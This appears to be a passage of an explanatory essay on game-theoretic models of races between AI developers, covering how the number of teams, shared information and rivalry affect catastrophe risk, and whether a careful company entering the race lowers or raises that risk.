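- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
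- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* is 1 if the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it doesn't mind who wins.

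Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. They will all choose the same *s*, and each will win with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added a risk of ε. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

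*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which means *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ/(*en*) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

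| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the model, having more teams usually increases the danger, and surprisingly, so does having more information. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. If the model is even roughly right, public rankings that show several companies almost level are worrying.

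Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and just over 1 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

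In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot leave the race or agree to slow down, and any team willing to go slowly enough can be completely safe. The model is most useful for showing how much the risk depends on *e*. With five teams, μ = 2 and no information, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.2 cuts the risk from 60 per cent to zero. Companies and governments that describe a rival's victory as a catastrophe may therefore be increasing the danger they fear.

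### What newer models add

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing makes sense for neither, and a leader that has gone too far will pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what they expect of each other.

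Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the older model, information about rivals has the opposite effect, because teams choose a safety level only once and learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut corners. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use the information to see that a rival is holding back. Real companies keep adjusting, so the newer result is probably the better guide to a conditional commitment, which depends on seeing what the others do.

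*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) applies similar reasoning to two governments choosing whether to race towards superintelligence. Racing is most tempting when they are almost level. If both think losing control would be bad enough, both prefer to pause, whatever the other does. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or a leader may pause while the country behind it races to overtake. The last case is a problem for the view that one country's restraint will encourage others to follow. Two of the team have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but their model also shows when a ban would fail.

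*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift some of those resources from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, they race even though they expect AGI's arrival to do them more harm than good, because no firm gains by leaving the race to the others.

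Gan's model tests the replacement argument most directly, because it shows what happens when one of three companies holds back. If that company cuts its research almost to nothing, its two rivals slow down too, rather than making up for the lost research. They reduce the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 per cent to 35, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 57. Most of this reduction doesn't depend on the rivals' response. Even if they stayed at 50 per cent, Gan's formula would put the risk at about 61 per cent, because each company's own research contributes a third of the danger.

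An 18-point reduction is enormous when the harm is a global catastrophe. But a rule binding all three companies would cut the risk to 6 per cent, about four times the reduction one company achieves alone. If the commercial prize were smaller, rivals might speed up in response to one company's modest slowdown. Gan also chose a level of competition that makes the companies devote half their computing power to research, so the model illustrates how the forces interact but does not measure them.

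Leaks look less harmful than expected in this model. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish more slowly and less completely, and publication also helps foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

### Would a careful company make things safer?

The better-us argument that founders of AI companies have made can be written as a short calculation. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful company wins and *b* the risk if anyone else does. Let *q* be its chance of winning, and let *d* be the risk that its entry adds by making everyone go faster. If the company stays out, the risk is *b*. If it enters, the risk is

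*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* + *d*

Entry therefore reduces the risk only if

*q*(*b* − *a*) > *d*

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 15 per cent, *b* is 30 per cent and *q* is 25 per cent. The left-hand side is then 0.25 × 15, or 3.75 percentage points. If the company's entry adds 2 points by speeding up its rivals, the total risk falls from 30 per cent to 28.25. If it adds 5, the total rises to 31.25, even though the company is half as risky as its competitors.

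Precautions also take time and money, so a company careful enough to halve the risk may have less than a 25 per cent chance of coming first. If it skips precautions to keep up and *a* rises to 25 per cent, the benefit shrinks to 1.25 points.

The calculation leaves out a benefit that AI companies often emphasise: a careful company may make its competitors safer. Suppose its safety research and political influence reduce the competitors' risk from 30 per cent to 27. Since the competitors win three times out of four, this lowers the overall risk by another 2.25 points, and entry now helps as long as *d* is below 6. The idea has some theoretical support, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public competitor can improve welfare in some circumstances, but a private company that has to satisfy investors may behave differently.

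A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes only one winner. If Arbel and Tokson are right that there is no finish line, the careful company may come first and a careless one may build an equally powerful system a few months later. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or 40.5 per cent. The careful company would then have made a catastrophe more likely than if it had stayed out, even if it sped nobody up. To avoid this, it has to use its lead to reduce the danger from others, such as by supplying defences or persuading governments to restrain them, and it should be able to say how it would do so.

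Of the four quantities, *d* is the least known. Experts disagree widely about *a* and *b*, but they can at least examine each company's safeguards, and they can get some idea of *q* from a company's money, chips and past AI models. Estimating *d* requires knowing how quickly the other companies would have moved if this one had never existed. Models of the race differ widely on this. In Gan's model, going from two companies to three raises the risk from 53 to 75 per cent, far more than a careful entrant could plausibly offset, but going from four to five makes no difference, because everyone is already racing as fast as possible. The better-us argument may therefore be more convincing from a company that joins a crowded race than from one that helps to start it. However, in another version of Gan's model, where every company adds its own fixed amount of danger, a fifth company does increase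 the risk.

Even a favourable result might not make entry permissible. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 15 per cent chance of killing a patient who would otherwise face a 30 per cent chance of dying, but only if the patient agrees. Almost none of the people whom an AI company puts at risk have agreed to it. A defender can answer that they did not agree to the higher risk they would face without the company either, and would presumably choose the lower one. This answer has some force if the estimates are right, but the company made both estimates and has a financial interest in entering.

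If an established company leaves, it may not undo all the acceleration that its entry caused, because its competitors already have its discoveries and would probably gain some of its staff and chips. The company may also have influence that a newcomer lacks, including the power to make its departure a public warning. Staying could therefore be right even for a company that should not have entered. It could also become wrong for a company that was right to enter, if its rivals come to depend on copying it.
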